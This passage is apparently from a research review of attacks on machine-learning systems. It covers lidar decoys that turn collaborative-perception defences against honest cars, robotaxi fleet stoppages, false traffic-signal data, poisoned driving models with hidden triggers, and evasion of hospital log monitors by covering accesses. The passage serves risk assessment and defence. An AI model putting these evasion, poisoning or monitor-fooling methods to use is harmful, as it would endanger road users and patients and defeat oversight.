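All these defences treat disagreement as a sign of tampering. *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that exploits this without breaking into a vehicle or sending any data. The attacker puts an object on the road that looks different to lidar from different directions. One design is two parallel boards with a gap between them. The boards return a car-shaped profile from the side, but from directly behind, the laser beams pass through the gap and hit the road. Another design is an ordinary car with a small panel on the back, which a passer-by might take for luggage.

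The car behind the object then reports nothing there, while cars to the side report a vehicle. All of them are sending genuine data, but because the car behind is in the minority, the defence may classify it as compromised and reduce its influence or exclude it. The other cars then lose information about anything only that car could detect.

In one simulated set-up, a defence named MATE flagged or suppressed the uncompromised car in up to 87.76% of scenarios with the object present. It still flagged the car in 12.93% of scenarios when an ordinary vehicle took the object's place. The gap was narrower in real-world recordings, at 55% with the object and 28% without it.

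The damage to detection was much smaller than these rates suggest. Liu and colleagues measured detection by average precision, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed objects and false detections. The score fell by up to 6.0 points across the full set of scenarios, and by up to 13 when the attacker could pick favourable ones. The 6.0-point loss occurred with a defence called LUCIA. LUCIA flagged the uncompromised car about as often with the odd object present (33%) as without it (32%), so much of the loss probably came from the object being hard to detect. In MATE's worst case, the score fell by about 4 points. Excluding the victim from every frame would lower the score by 5 to 11 points, depending on the model.

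A loss of a few points, averaged over thousands of objects, is a poor guide to the consequences at a particular junction, where the excluded car may have been the only one that could see a child behind a van.

The proposed remedy has each vehicle run the defence's check on its own data first. If a region looks suspicious, the vehicle marks it as uncertain, and the others ignore that region when they judge how far to trust the vehicle. This reduced the attack's success rate by 35% to 100%. In the worst MATE case, the rate fell from 88% to about 29%, still more than double the rate for an ordinary car without the remedy. A compromised vehicle could misuse the marking to withhold data about a real hazard without losing trust, which Liu and colleagues leave out of scope.

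Limited physical evidence suggests that the attack could work. The team built full-size versions of the two designs by hand and scanned them with a real lidar on a closed road. A standard detector missed both from behind but found both from the side. However, every vehicle was stationary, and the team tested only the basic shapes because the computer-optimised versions existed only as 1:35 scale prints. Nobody has yet tested either design by towing it through traffic past cars that share data.

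### A sensitive check also punishes genuine disagreement

Most of these defences compute a disagreement score for each vehicle and flag any vehicle whose score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches subtler false data, but it also flags uncompromised vehicles, which disagree because they view a scene from different angles, measure at slightly different moments and misjudge their own positions by a few centimetres. An attacker who can raise their scores can choose which one gets excluded. Liu and colleagues call this a sensitivity–attribution dilemma.

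LUCIA compares blurred versions of the vehicles' feature maps, and the researchers tested it with different amounts of blurring. More blurring made it harder to turn LUCIA against an uncompromised car because it removed fine detail, but LUCIA needs that detail to detect a false object. Another defence, ROBOSAC, compares complete lists of detections, so one disputed object rarely changes its result. This helped it resist the physical object well, but also made it miss nearly all of the small shifts that Zhang, Zhang and Mao tested.

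Putting the two 2026 studies side by side gives a less tidy result for the other defences. The figures below are for simulated traffic.

| Defence | What it compares | Small-shift attacks detected | Uncompromised car flagged, highest rate | With an ordinary car in the object's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAD | Maps of free and occupied space | 5–13% | 51% | No figure |
| LUCIA | Feature maps | 5–8% | 57% | 37% |
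| MADE | Feature maps and detections | About 7% | 52% | 10% |
| MATE | Objects tracked over time | 5% or less | 88% | 13% |

MATE did badly on both counts. It is very sensitive to one vehicle reporting an object that another does not, but almost insensitive to an object reported in slightly the wrong place. The dilemma is real, but added vulnerability does not always bring an equal gain in protection. A better design could probably improve on both, and the small-area comparison and the self-check are early attempts. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving*, a research survey, describes another attempt, in which the system learns how well each pair of vehicles normally agrees and adjusts their influence as the attack changes (*Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)*, 2026).

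A car could also avoid part of the problem by letting other vehicles' data add hazards but never remove or move one that its own sensors detect. An attacker could then still cause needless braking, but could not hide a stopped car that the victim's own sensors detect. The rule would not help with a pedestrian whom only other vehicles can detect, which is the case where sharing is most useful. Zhang, Zhang and Mao discuss a related idea, ignoring remote data wherever local sensing is good enough, and conclude that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably without losing hidden objects.

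### What an attacker would need

Both 2026 attacks assume that the attacker knows the perception model in detail. Zhang, Zhang and Mao argue that this is natural when all vehicles run the same model, because attackers can inspect the copy in their own car. When the attacker and victim used different models that translated their features into a common format, the attack still successfully moved the object in 87.5% of single-frame tests. For the physical object, the attacker needs to know more, including the defence's logic and thresholds, but only while designing it.

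The researchers attacked academic, open-source models. Commercial systems would be harder to study because a manufacturer may encrypt its software or use defences it has not published. The small-shift attack also needs a suitable vehicle near the victim, but 102 of 120 simulated scenarios had one within 10 metres.

The small-shift attack works on driving software with separate stages for detection, tracking and prediction. Some newer systems instead use a single end-to-end model to turn sensor data into a driving path, and *Research Challenges and Progress in the End-to-End V2X* (2025) covers research that extends this approach to shared data. Zhang, Zhang and Mao did not test end-to-end models. These models might be less vulnerable because they have no separate tracker to mislead, but it would be unwise to assume this, since they still have to infer motion from successive frames. Liu and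 colleagues tested only lidar, and a car with cameras might detect that a vehicle-shaped object consists of two boards.

The risk to robotaxis depends mainly on whether they accept live data from other vehicles. Waymo's head of onboard engineering, Srikanth Thirumalai, described lidar and radar to Fortune (2025) as "an additional safety net". This suggests that the cars depend mainly on their own sensors, though it does not rule out sharing between cars. Similarly, participants in ITS America's *Automated Vehicle Standing Advisory Committee Cross Industry Report* (2021) said that companies were designing automated vehicles to work without special infrastructure, though they agreed that communication could improve safety.

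Waymo's *Partnering with Waze to help cities patch their potholes* (2026) describes a pilot in which Waymo cars detect potholes and cities receive the locations through a Waze platform. A false report might waste a repair crew's time, but the data go to road officials, not to other cars' braking systems.

### How far vehicles share sensor data in 2026

Millions of cars already exchange messages, but these are mostly warnings for drivers. CleanTechnica's *A milestone for greater road safety* (2025) reports that Volkswagen has built more than two million vehicles for Europe with Car2X, a direct radio link between vehicles and roadside equipment. Neacsu's *Car2X vehicle-to-everything technology aims to reduce crashes in Europe* gives the example of a car that has broken down beyond a blind curve, where an approaching driver sees a warning on the dashboard. A false message could startle or annoy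 that driver, who would still decide whether to brake.

Sharing actual sensor data is at the trial stage in Europe and the United States. *C-V2X continues to drive the automotive transformation*, from the connected-vehicle industry association 5GAA, reports what the association calls the first on-road demonstration of two vehicles sharing sensor data over a direct 5G link. The shared data again produced a warning, about a pedestrian at an obstructed junction. 5GAA expects manufacturers to start fitting the technology to mass-market models between 2026 and 2029.

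The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA, 2025) tested whether a roadside thermal sensor could alert an automated vehicle to a pedestrian on a crossing. The system relayed detections in under 6.5 milliseconds on average, but the vehicle was stationary throughout. FHWA is also studying a standard message format for sensor data at junctions with traffic lights. A common format would let different makes of car work together, but attackers would also need to learn only one format.

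China has gone furthest in connecting vehicles by radio with one another and with roadside equipment. TechInsights' *China C-V2X* (2026) counts 20 cities with full coverage and more than 11,000 roadside units for C-V2X, a family of radio standards for these connections. Yet only about 4% of vehicles had C-V2X in 2025, across fewer than 30 models. In July, the news outlet Internet Info Agency (2026) reported over 60,000 "intelligent devices" serving more than 100,000 vehicles in the country's 20 pilot cities, a larger count that probably includes equipment other than radio units. None of these figures shows how many vehicles use other vehicles' sensor data to make driving decisions, and a vehicle can have the radio without doing so.

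TechInsights forecasts that about 25% of Chinese vehicles will have C-V2X by 2030 if the government tightens its requirements. In January, Internet Info Agency reported on a draft Chinese standard for roadside equipment and listed ten functions deemed ready for wide use. One of them is cooperative automated emergency collision avoidance, in which a message from outside the car could make it brake or steer before the driver has time to question the message.

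## How much harm could a compromised fleet do?

A poisoned model or a false message harms people only by changing how the cars behave on the road. The effects could range from a passenger getting home late to a string of fatal crashes. The table below ranks five kinds of harm from mild to catastrophic.

| Level | How a compromised model could cause it | Main evidence | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
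| 1. Hesitation and lost service | Cars stop to ask for help, or the company suspends the service | Stoppages in San Francisco (2025) and Wuhan (2026) | Strong |
| 2. Blocked roads | Many cars stop in traffic lanes | The same stoppages, plus simulations of whole cities | Strong for local jams, weak for a whole city |
| 3. Delayed emergency vehicles | Stopped cars block ambulances and fire engines, and dispatchers lose time trying to get them moved | City records from San Francisco | Strong for the delays, silent on what happened to patients |
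| 4. Single crashes | A car misses a hazard, brakes for nothing, or stops where the driver behind cannot avoid it | Crashes with no attacker, plus simulated attacks | Strong that such errors cause crashes, weaker that an attacker could cause them on a real road |
| 5. Many crashes at once | One update or trigger makes many cars fail together | Reasoning from shared software | Weak |

The ranking is rough, because a blocked ambulance can lead to a death, while many crashes cause only minor damage. The best evidence comes from two evenings when large numbers of robotaxis stopped. No one has shown that an attacker caused either incident.

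### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo cars stopped in the middle of junctions and other drivers had to swerve around them.

The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask remote assistance to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog. Cars blocked junctions because they wait in place until someone answers.

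Waymo (2026) told California's transport regulator in a filing that some traffic lights had failed by noon, but that its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. Requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 pm, and the company suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo notes that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

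Some accounts report the number of stops as the number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, and the county transportation authority's summary of a city hearing (SFCTA, 2026) repeats the error. Far fewer cars were unable to leave by themselves. Waymo told KQED that its own crews or tow trucks retrieved cars 62 times and that first responders moved two more.

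A backlog like this can appear suddenly. Suppose 70 remote staff serve 3,000 cars, roughly Waymo's numbers in early 2026, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. The staff can then handle 140 requests a minute, enough for every car to ask once every 21 minutes. As long as cars ask less often than that, they get an answer almost at once. If every car asks after ten minutes of driving, the staff fall behind, and waits grow until each car is again asking only once every 21 minutes:

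average wait ≈ 3,000 ÷ 140 − 10 ≈ 11 minutes.

The 30 seconds and the ten minutes are invented, and a company can call in more staff. But the example shows that an attacker could cause a stoppage with a compromised model that sends too many requests for help, without making any car drive badly. Because the same staff serve every city, cars far from the original problem could have to wait too.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and it can now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. Both measures are good remedies for a power cut, but they would do less about a surge of requests with another cause.

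### Delayed ambulances and fire engines

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed on behalf of the city's transport, police, fire and emergency departments, describes three cases in which Waymo cars got in the way of the fire department.

In the first incident, firefighters at the substation fire had to move a car to make room for more fire engines. In the second, a disabled Waymo car stopped an ambulance that dispatchers had sent at 5:14 pm. Staff called Waymo's hotline at 5:28 and 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. In the third, a car completely blocked a street that a fire engine needed to reach a burning building. The blocked engine was a reinforcement, and the first had already arrived within four minutes.

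Emergency dispatchers also lost time. They spent two hours and 36 minutes on 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, including one 53-minute call spent mostly on hold. That day, the emergency number received about 40% more calls than average. Stopped Waymo cars blocked public transport vehicles at least seven times, delaying one by 41 minutes.

Suspending the service did not end the trouble quickly, because the cars already on the street still had to get out of the way. The city recorded 42 incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had stopped taking passengers.

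These figures may understate or overstate the harm the cars caused. SFMTA says that its staff put their normal duties ahead of record-keeping, so the true number of incidents was probably higher. The city counts at least four incidents in which first responders moved a car, twice Waymo's figure. It also says that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout. The ambulance case is the most convincing, because the city logged the times and identified what was blocking the way. The filing does not include the patient's outcome.

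Similar problems occurred on other days. On 8 June 2025, during an earlier emergency, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline, and Waymo addressed the problem only after a text from the mayor. KQED reports that in March 2026 a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

The stoppage in Wuhan was more abrupt. Information Age reported that robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the streets at about 9 pm and turned on their hazard lights. Some were on the city's ring roads, where traffic moves faster than at a San Francisco junction.

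Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure". They said passengers had left the cars safely, nobody was hurt, and the investigation was continuing. A traffic police officer gave the figure of at least 100 cars in a video published by a Shanghai news outlet.

*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026), a press report, describes videos of cars that other vehicles had hit from behind. One passenger, Lu Guanggu, spent nearly two hours on a trip that normally takes 20 minutes. His car had stopped on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. The doors opened, but he stayed inside because of the heavy traffic going past. After about half an hour, the car played a recorded message giving a "network issue" as the cause.

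Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that so many cars stopping at once probably meant they had lost contact with Baidu's servers, not that the driving software had failed. By July, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese account of the hundred days after the stoppage, was stating as fact that lost communication with the cloud made the cars stop where they were. It reports about 80 to 100 stopped cars and several rear-end collisions, but gives no source for the cause.

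The Chinese financial news site FintecDaily reported in September, in *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause of the stoppage or its fixes. Wuhan's transport bureau had promised, two days after the stoppage, to publish the results of its investigation. The cars returned to parts of the city in early August, after about four months without service.

One passenger reached customer service within seconds through the emergency button, according to FintecDaily. 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reports that another passenger said the system repeatedly cut off his emergency calls and that he phoned customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered.

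If the network explanation is right, the driving model was not at fault. That matters for judging how likely an attack on the model is, but much less for judging the harm, because a compromised model that stopped every car would leave them in the same places.

About 100 cars stopped in traffic one evening in Wuhan without injuring anyone. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. If each stop was an independent trial, zero injuries in 100 stops is consistent, at 95% confidence, with an injury rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, 3,000 cars stopping at once would injure about 90 people. The true rate may be far lower, and it surely depends on the road and the time of day.

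### Moscow, 1 September 2022

Attackers have also deliberately caused a traffic jam without compromising a driving model. They sent many false orders through the Yandex Taxi app, directing drivers to the same part of western Moscow. Newsweek quotes the company as saying that "several dozen drivers" received the orders and that it had fixed the flaw the attackers used. Nobody had claimed responsibility, and the motive was unclear.

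Accounts of the delay differ. Yandex said in a statement quoted by TaxiPoint that drivers spent about 40 minutes in traffic. The Runway, an Australian air force website, cites a press report of a three-hour jam. Both figures could be true if the jam lasted longer than any one driver stayed in it, though Yandex had a reason to play down the attack.

The taxis' human drivers could have refused to join the queue, but most had no reason to distrust the order. A driverless car would be even less likely to reject it. The Moscow case is therefore good evidence that false dispatch orders can gather vehicles in one place, and it supports the earlier concern about control centres. It reached only the second level of the severity scale, with a few dozen cars on one major road.

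### How many stopped cars would it take to block a city?

Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019) studied a much larger stoppage in *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*. They first simulated a straight road, stopping some of the cars at random and letting the rest drive around them. Traffic usually either continued at a reduced rate or came to a complete halt. It halted when the stopped cars happened to be nearly side by side across every lane, leaving no gap for other cars to get through.

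This depends only on where the stopped cars are, so a formula can replace the simulation. For a road of length L with ℓ lanes and ρ stopped cars per kilometre in each lane, the probability of a complete block is

P = 1 − [1 − q^(ℓ−1)]^((Lρ)^ℓ), where q = (s/L)(2 − s/L).

Here s is 14 metres, twice the space one car takes up in dense traffic, and q is the probability that two stopped cars in neighbouring lanes are within s of each other. The exponent (Lρ)^ℓ is the number of ways to pick one stopped car from each lane.

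Take a one-kilometre road with six stopped cars in each lane, so that q is about 0.028. With two lanes there are 36 possible pairs, and

P = 1 − (1 − 0.028)³⁶ ≈ 64%.

With three lanes there are 216 possible combinations, but all three cars must line up to close the road, so the probability of closure falls to about 15%. Extra lanes make less difference as more cars stop. With 13 stopped cars per lane, the three-lane road closes about 82% of the time.

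Vivek and colleagues then applied the formula to the street map of Manhattan, closing each street at random according to its own probability. With up to about 10 stopped cars per kilometre of lane, only small areas were cut off. At about 13, the street network broke into separate pieces of similar size, and access to hospitals and fire stations dropped sharply. Above 20, nearly every road was blocked. The threshold of 13 is about 10% of the cars that would fit on Manhattan's roads, or roughly 30% of those present in medium traffic.

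More than 95% of the road network stayed connected when fewer than about 2,500 cars were stopped. But in one random run, 2,500 stopped cars closed over 70% of the roads in the neighbourhood just south of Central Park.

By these figures, today's robotaxi fleets are too small to fragment a large city. In March 2026 KQED put Waymo's fleet at about 3,000 cars nationwide, and only 829 were in the blacked-out part of San Francisco during the outage. The fleet has grown since, but it is still spread over many cities. By contrast, Honda, Toyota, Ford and General Motors each account for around 10% of the vehicles registered in New York State. In the model, an attacker who stopped every vehicle from one of these manufacturers at rush hour would have a more than 40% chance of fragmenting the city, and stopping every vehicle from two of them would raise that to more than 95%.

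Those last figures apply only if a hack stops every car from the manufacturer and nobody can restart them. An attack on the engine controls might do that. A compromised model for lane keeping or automatic braking probably would not, because the driver could switch the feature off and drive away. The manufacturer scenario therefore mainly describes ordinary hacking. The general results for stopped cars apply better to driverless vehicles.

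Some of the model's assumptions make the threshold too low, and others make it too high. Vivek and colleagues looked only at the immediate aftermath, before anyone tows a car or pushes it to the kerb. Their formula also treats every single-lane street as closed at even a tiny density of stopped cars, which exaggerates the damage from a small attack. But they assume that the cars stop in random positions and cause no crashes. Real robotaxis gather where the passengers are, and a quarter of San Francisco's reported incidents mentioned more than one car. An attacker who struck when many cars were near a bridge or a tunnel might need far fewer than 13 per kilometre.

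The study also proposes splitting the city's connected cars across 20 separate networks, with 5% of the cars on each, so that a hack of any one network would fragment Manhattan less than 10% of the time. This separation works only if the networks do not share an update server or a password that lets the attacker into all of them.

### False data sent to traffic lights

A compromised car can also jam a junction while parked beside it. *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this in simulation on I-SIG, a system sponsored by the US Department of Transportation that sets traffic lights using the positions and speeds that vehicles broadcast. I-SIG had cut total delay by 26.6% in earlier tests. It uses a planning algorithm, not a trained model, but the attack resembles an evasion attack on such a model.

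In its default setting, I-SIG first tries to serve every vehicle it expects, and only then to reduce waiting. If the attacker's car reports that it will arrive late, the system holds the green light for it while real cars queue in other directions. Chen and colleagues call this the last vehicle advantage. The strongest single attacks of this type increased delay by 68.1%, which more than cancels the benefit of the system:

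(1 − 0.266) × (1 + 0.681) ≈ 1.23.

Drivers would then lose about 23% more time than with ordinary traffic lights.

For a more realistic test, the team filmed a real junction for an hour, counted the cars and reproduced the traffic in a simulator. Continuous attacks from one car raised total delay by 46% to 67% in the default setting, depending on the share of vehicles with radios.

The attack worked even better when I-SIG planned further ahead and many cars had no radio. The system has to estimate where those cars are, and the attacker's message could make it infer a long queue that did not exist. Delay increased by up to 193%. Left-turning cars overflowed their lane and blocked traffic going straight. During the jam, about 22% of vehicles took more than seven minutes for a trip that normally takes half a minute.

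But when every car had a radio and the system planned further ahead, the attack added less than 5%. Much of the weakness therefore came from limited computing power at the roadside and from guessing about cars that send no data, and both problems should matter less over time.

Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker had the system's source code. *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks* (Huang, Wong and colleagues, 2020), which shares several authors with that study, calls this kind of assumption unrealistic. Its attacker instead watched the broadcast messages and trained a simple model to imitate the system's decisions. This attack increased delay by 19% when the attacker added one false vehicle at a time, and by 23% with up to ten. These increases are still a nuisance, but they are much smaller than the headline figures from 2018.

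Both teams simulated a single junction, so neither could show whether a jam would spread across a city or how soon traffic staff would notice it. Huang and colleagues explain that separate hardware in the roadside cabinet prevents conflicting directions from having a green light at the same time. False vehicle data can therefore delay people at a junction, but cannot use the lights to send crossing traffic into a collision. More recently, *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control* (Shen, Wan and colleagues) proposes using roadside sensors to check what the vehicles report.

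### From stopped cars to single crashes

The failures so far mostly involve cars that stop. A stopped car can cause a crash, as the reported rear-end collisions in Wuhan suggest, but a car that fails to stop is usually more dangerous. In Tempe, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian with no attacker involved, so an attacker who reproduced the same kind of error at the wrong moment could probably kill someone too.

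The evidence for that second step is experimental. In simulation, false data from one car made another brake too late to avoid a real obstacle, and a poisoned model planned a path through a cyclist. *A Blockchain-Based Architecture for Traffic Signal Control Systems* (2019) mentions earlier work in which false messages between vehicles led to collisions, but gives no details. None of this shows how often a commercial car, with all its sensors and checks, would hit something.

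None of the three public incidents is a confirmed case of someone harming people on a public road by manipulating a driving model. In San Francisco a power cut overloaded Waymo's staff, in Wuhan the police found a system failure, and in Moscow the attackers manipulated orders to human drivers. In 2019, Vivek and colleagues wrote that there was no precedent for a large-scale hack of vehicles. They cite a well-known demonstration from 2015, in which researchers remotely disabled a Jeep on a highway with a journalist inside, but that attack targeted the car's ordinary electronics.

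An accident report that mentions no attack is weak evidence that none took place, because investigators would find evasion only if they had a reason to examine the recorded inputs. An isolated crash would probably look like an ordinary mistake, but a hundred crashes in one minute would not.

### Could one attack kill many people?

A compromised fleet might cause mass casualties partly because many vehicles could crash at the same time. Emergency services depend on crashes being spread out over time. Vivek and colleagues found at most about 30 traffic accidents in progress at once in New York City's records. A model that misbehaved on a chosen date could cause more than that within seconds.

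Some invented numbers show what the result would depend on. Suppose 3,000 robotaxis receive a model that ignores all obstacles from a certain moment. Half of the cars are moving, and one in ten of those is about to meet a person or vehicle that it would have to brake for. The number of potential collisions is

3,000 × 1/2 × 1/10 = 150.

A separate safety check might have an 80% chance of preventing each collision. If it succeeds or fails independently in each car, about 30 cars would crash instead of 150. But every car runs the same check and the same model. If the check depends on an object list that the attacker has corrupted, it may fail in every car, and the number of crashes is then likely to be closer to 0 or 150 than to 30.

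Speed would affect how many of those crashes were fatal. A car at 100 km/h has four times the kinetic energy of the same car at 50 km/h, and Waymo's cars have driven on freeways as well as city streets. With a hidden trigger, the compromised model could reach the whole fleet before anything went wrong.

One good reason to expect less harm is the separate safety check. If the check used its own sensor data and simple rules, such as braking whenever radar detects something solid directly ahead, an attacker would have to defeat two different systems. Waymo's onboard layer offers only part of this protection because it depends to some extent on the main model's perception.

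Low city speeds also limit the harm, because cars can stop in a short distance and their occupants usually survive a collision. Low speeds protect pedestrians and cyclists less. Most of the vehicles around a robotaxi have human drivers or another company's software, and many of those drivers would brake or steer away from a car that behaved strangely. The collisions in Wuhan indicate that they would not always avoid a crash.

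The operator can also shut the fleet down, but how much this helps depends on the trigger. In San Francisco, nearly an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of service. If a trigger made one car crash every ten minutes, a response that slow would still limit the attack to about six crashes, and a company would surely react faster to crashes than to a queue of requests. Shutting down is useless if the trigger acts on every car in the same second. However, a simultaneous attack is harder to arrange, because a date or a remote command would have to influence a model that normally works from camera, lidar and radar data. The attacker would probably need to alter the surrounding software as well as the training data.

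A compromised fleet of private cars could do more harm than a compromised robotaxi fleet, because a large manufacturer has far more vehicles on the road, many of them travelling at motorway speed at any given time. If a faulty update made 100,000 moving cars brake or swerve at once and one in a thousand had a serious crash, there would be 100 serious crashes. The harm might be smaller because a manufacturer's models do not all run the same software and drivers could take over, though they would have little time to correct a sudden swerve.

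The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether the last check before a collision shares a weakness with the model it checks, and how many moving cars one attacker can reach at once. For a robotaxi fleet of today's size, dozens of simultaneous crashes seem possible if that check is weak. Hundreds of deaths would require several other conditions, including high speeds and a trigger that works everywhere. No experiment has tested either outcome on a complete commercial system.

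A fleet could also contribute to many deaths without a crash. SFMTA asks regulators to plan for a major earthquake, in which broken gas pipes start fires while damaged roads leave few routes for fire engines and people trying to escape. A few hundred cars stopped on those routes could do more harm than on an ordinary day. The attacker would only have to make the cars stop, which has already happened twice by accident. But the attacker would have to wait for a disaster or cause one.

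## How can a hospital access model be made to admit the wrong person or shut out the right one?

A compromised model in a hospital would be harder to notice than a car stopped in a traffic lane. It might open a record or a drug cabinet to someone with no right to it (a wrongful grant) or deny access to a clinician who needs it (a wrongful denial). The attacker's options depend on whether the model decides on access, searches the access logs afterwards or matches faces. The best evidence is about models that search the logs, because researchers have tested attacks on them using a year of records from a real hospital.

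### Models that grant or refuse access

Nobi, Krishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Deep Learning Based Access Control*, replace the written policy with a neural network. They train it on existing permissions. Each example lists facts about a user, facts about a resource and four digits that show which of four operations, such as reading, the user may carry out. When a new request arrives, the system looks up the same facts, encodes them as binary digits and feeds them to the network, which returns a probability for each operation:

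p = f(u, r)

Here u stands for the facts about the user and r for the facts about the resource. The system grants the operation if p is above 0.5 and otherwise refuses it.

Nobi and colleagues use whatever facts the organisation already stores, such as an employee's join date, past accesses, the time of the request and the network profile. No administrator chooses which facts should count, so nobody has asked which of them a user could manipulate. A ward clerk cannot easily change her join date, but she can choose when she logs in, which computer she uses and which files she opens in the weeks beforehand. An evasion attack would look for a combination of such changes that pushes p above 0.5.

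Such an attack is harder than fooling a camera in one respect, because an attacker can alter a pixel imperceptibly but can't make a similarly small change to an attribute such as a person's department. But real permissions are irregular. In one dataset from Amazon, people with very similar attributes had entirely different access, and in another, some people with identical attributes did. A network trained on permissions like these may well have many cases where changing one attribute reverses its decision, though this is inferred from the data, not measured.

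Nobi and colleagues used two Amazon datasets and eight synthetic ones, none of them from a hospital. On most of the balanced datasets, the network granted fewer than 5% of the requests it should have refused and more than 95% of those it should have allowed. It wrongly granted requests much more often on the Amazon dataset in which 93% of the examples were approvals.

Even the better results would cause problems for hospital staff. If a hospital handles 100,000 legitimate requests a day and the model wrongly refuses 4% of them, staff will face 4,000 wrongful denials a day even without an attack. An attacker who added a few dozen more in one department could easily go unnoticed.

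These models can be poisoned because they learn from logs, access histories or existing permissions, as the survey by Nobi and colleagues explains. Existing permissions contain mistakes, which a model trained on them will treat as correct. *WAPP* (2026), a study of software that learns firewall rules for websites, points out that attackers can target live traffic when rules are learned from it. Its remedy is to filter out untrusted visitors before learning. That would help less in a hospital, where almost everyone in the log is a trusted employee.

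The obvious target for an attacker who wants to shut people out is a fact that the model applies to many users at once. *Environment Aware Deep Learning Based Access Control Model* (Chhetri, Bhatt and colleagues, 2024) adds facts about the surroundings to a neural network's inputs, such as a threat level that rises when sensors detect extreme heat. The network can then refuse certain operations to some or all users. The paper's example is an oil factory and its data are synthetic, but it mentions smart hospitals as another possible use. In such a hospital, one false sensor reading might lock a whole department out of a room.

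Language models that decide who gets access can wrongly grant it even without an attack. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) gives an example in which a model correctly gives a medical summary to a clinician, then also gives it to an office clerk. The models tested, including GPT-4o mini and Mistral 7B, are much less capable than today's, so current error rates may be lower.

*Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) studied smartphone permissions, using 14,682 decisions by people and models. It discusses passing uncertain cases back to the phone's user, who owns the data. A hospital could not do the same, because the person using the system is the one requesting access. If the model's input includes a reason typed by that person, an attacker can write one designed to make the model grant access.

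### Models that look for suspicious access

Fabbri and LeFevre (2011), in *Explanation-Based Auditing*, write that comprehensive access policies are often infeasible in health care because of the way people work there. For example, a children's nurse may have to open an elderly patient's record in an emergency. Many hospitals therefore let staff open almost any record, then check the log for improper access later. Compromising the monitor that checks the log can keep the hospital from discovering improper access, though it does not itself open any records.

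Some monitors check whether each access has a legitimate reason. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross-Provider Health Data Exchange* (Hoang, 2026) reports that Fabbri and LeFevre's method could explain more than 94% of accesses. On a day with 100,000 accesses, that could still leave nearly 6,000 unexplained.

Other monitors learn what normal work looks like. A European project described in *White paper on cybersecurity in the healthcare sector. The HEIR solution* (2023) trained a model on about 2.5 million anonymised log records covering 20 months at a hospital, then connected it to the live log, where it alerts the IT department to unexpected behaviour.

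Xu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *How to Cover up Anomalous Accesses to Electronic Health Records*, tested how easily an employee could deceive such a monitor. They used a year of logs from a major hospital, with 11,591 users and about 27 million accesses. Their neural network learned which staff usually open which patients' records from details such as the employee's role and department and the patient's age and diagnoses. It scored each access and flagged those below a threshold.

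Hospitals rarely share data on real misconduct, so Xu and colleagues simulated it, mainly by having employees open records at random. The network caught about 78% of these accesses and wrongly flagged about 10% of normal ones. The test data averaged 82,498 accesses a week, so that comes to more than 8,000 false alarms a week.

In the evasion attack, the employee also opened other patients' records in the same week so that the improper access would no longer look unusual. The attack counted as successful only if the monitor missed the improper access and every access made to hide it.

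| Covering accesses in the week | Success when the attacker used the model to choose them | Success with a simple similarity rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 40% | 12% |
| 10 | 60% | 14% |
| 50 | 77% | 9% |

The simple rule hid the improper access well, but the monitor caught so many of the covering accesses that an employee would have been better off not using the rule.

In the successful version of the attack, the employee had a full copy of the model and knew every access in the hospital that week. When the employee had only 30% of the log and made 50 covering accesses, the improper access still went undetected about 70% of the time, but the monitor began to catch the covering accesses. With 10% of the log, the attack was almost never better than doing nothing.

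Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, consider these assumptions unreasonable. A doctor or nurse would not normally have access to the monitoring model, and asking for it would look suspicious. A doctor who saw 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would observe about 140 accesses a week, whereas 30% of the weekly log is nearly 25,000. IT staff might have both the model and the log, but they could probably bypass the monitor altogether.

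The criticism is convincing when applied to ordinary clinical staff, but weaker for a technician who wants the monitor to seem to be working, because switching it off or deleting log entries could leave a gap that someone notices. Xu and colleagues say their findings pose no immediate concern for the systems hospitals now use.

### Poisoned logs and slow drift

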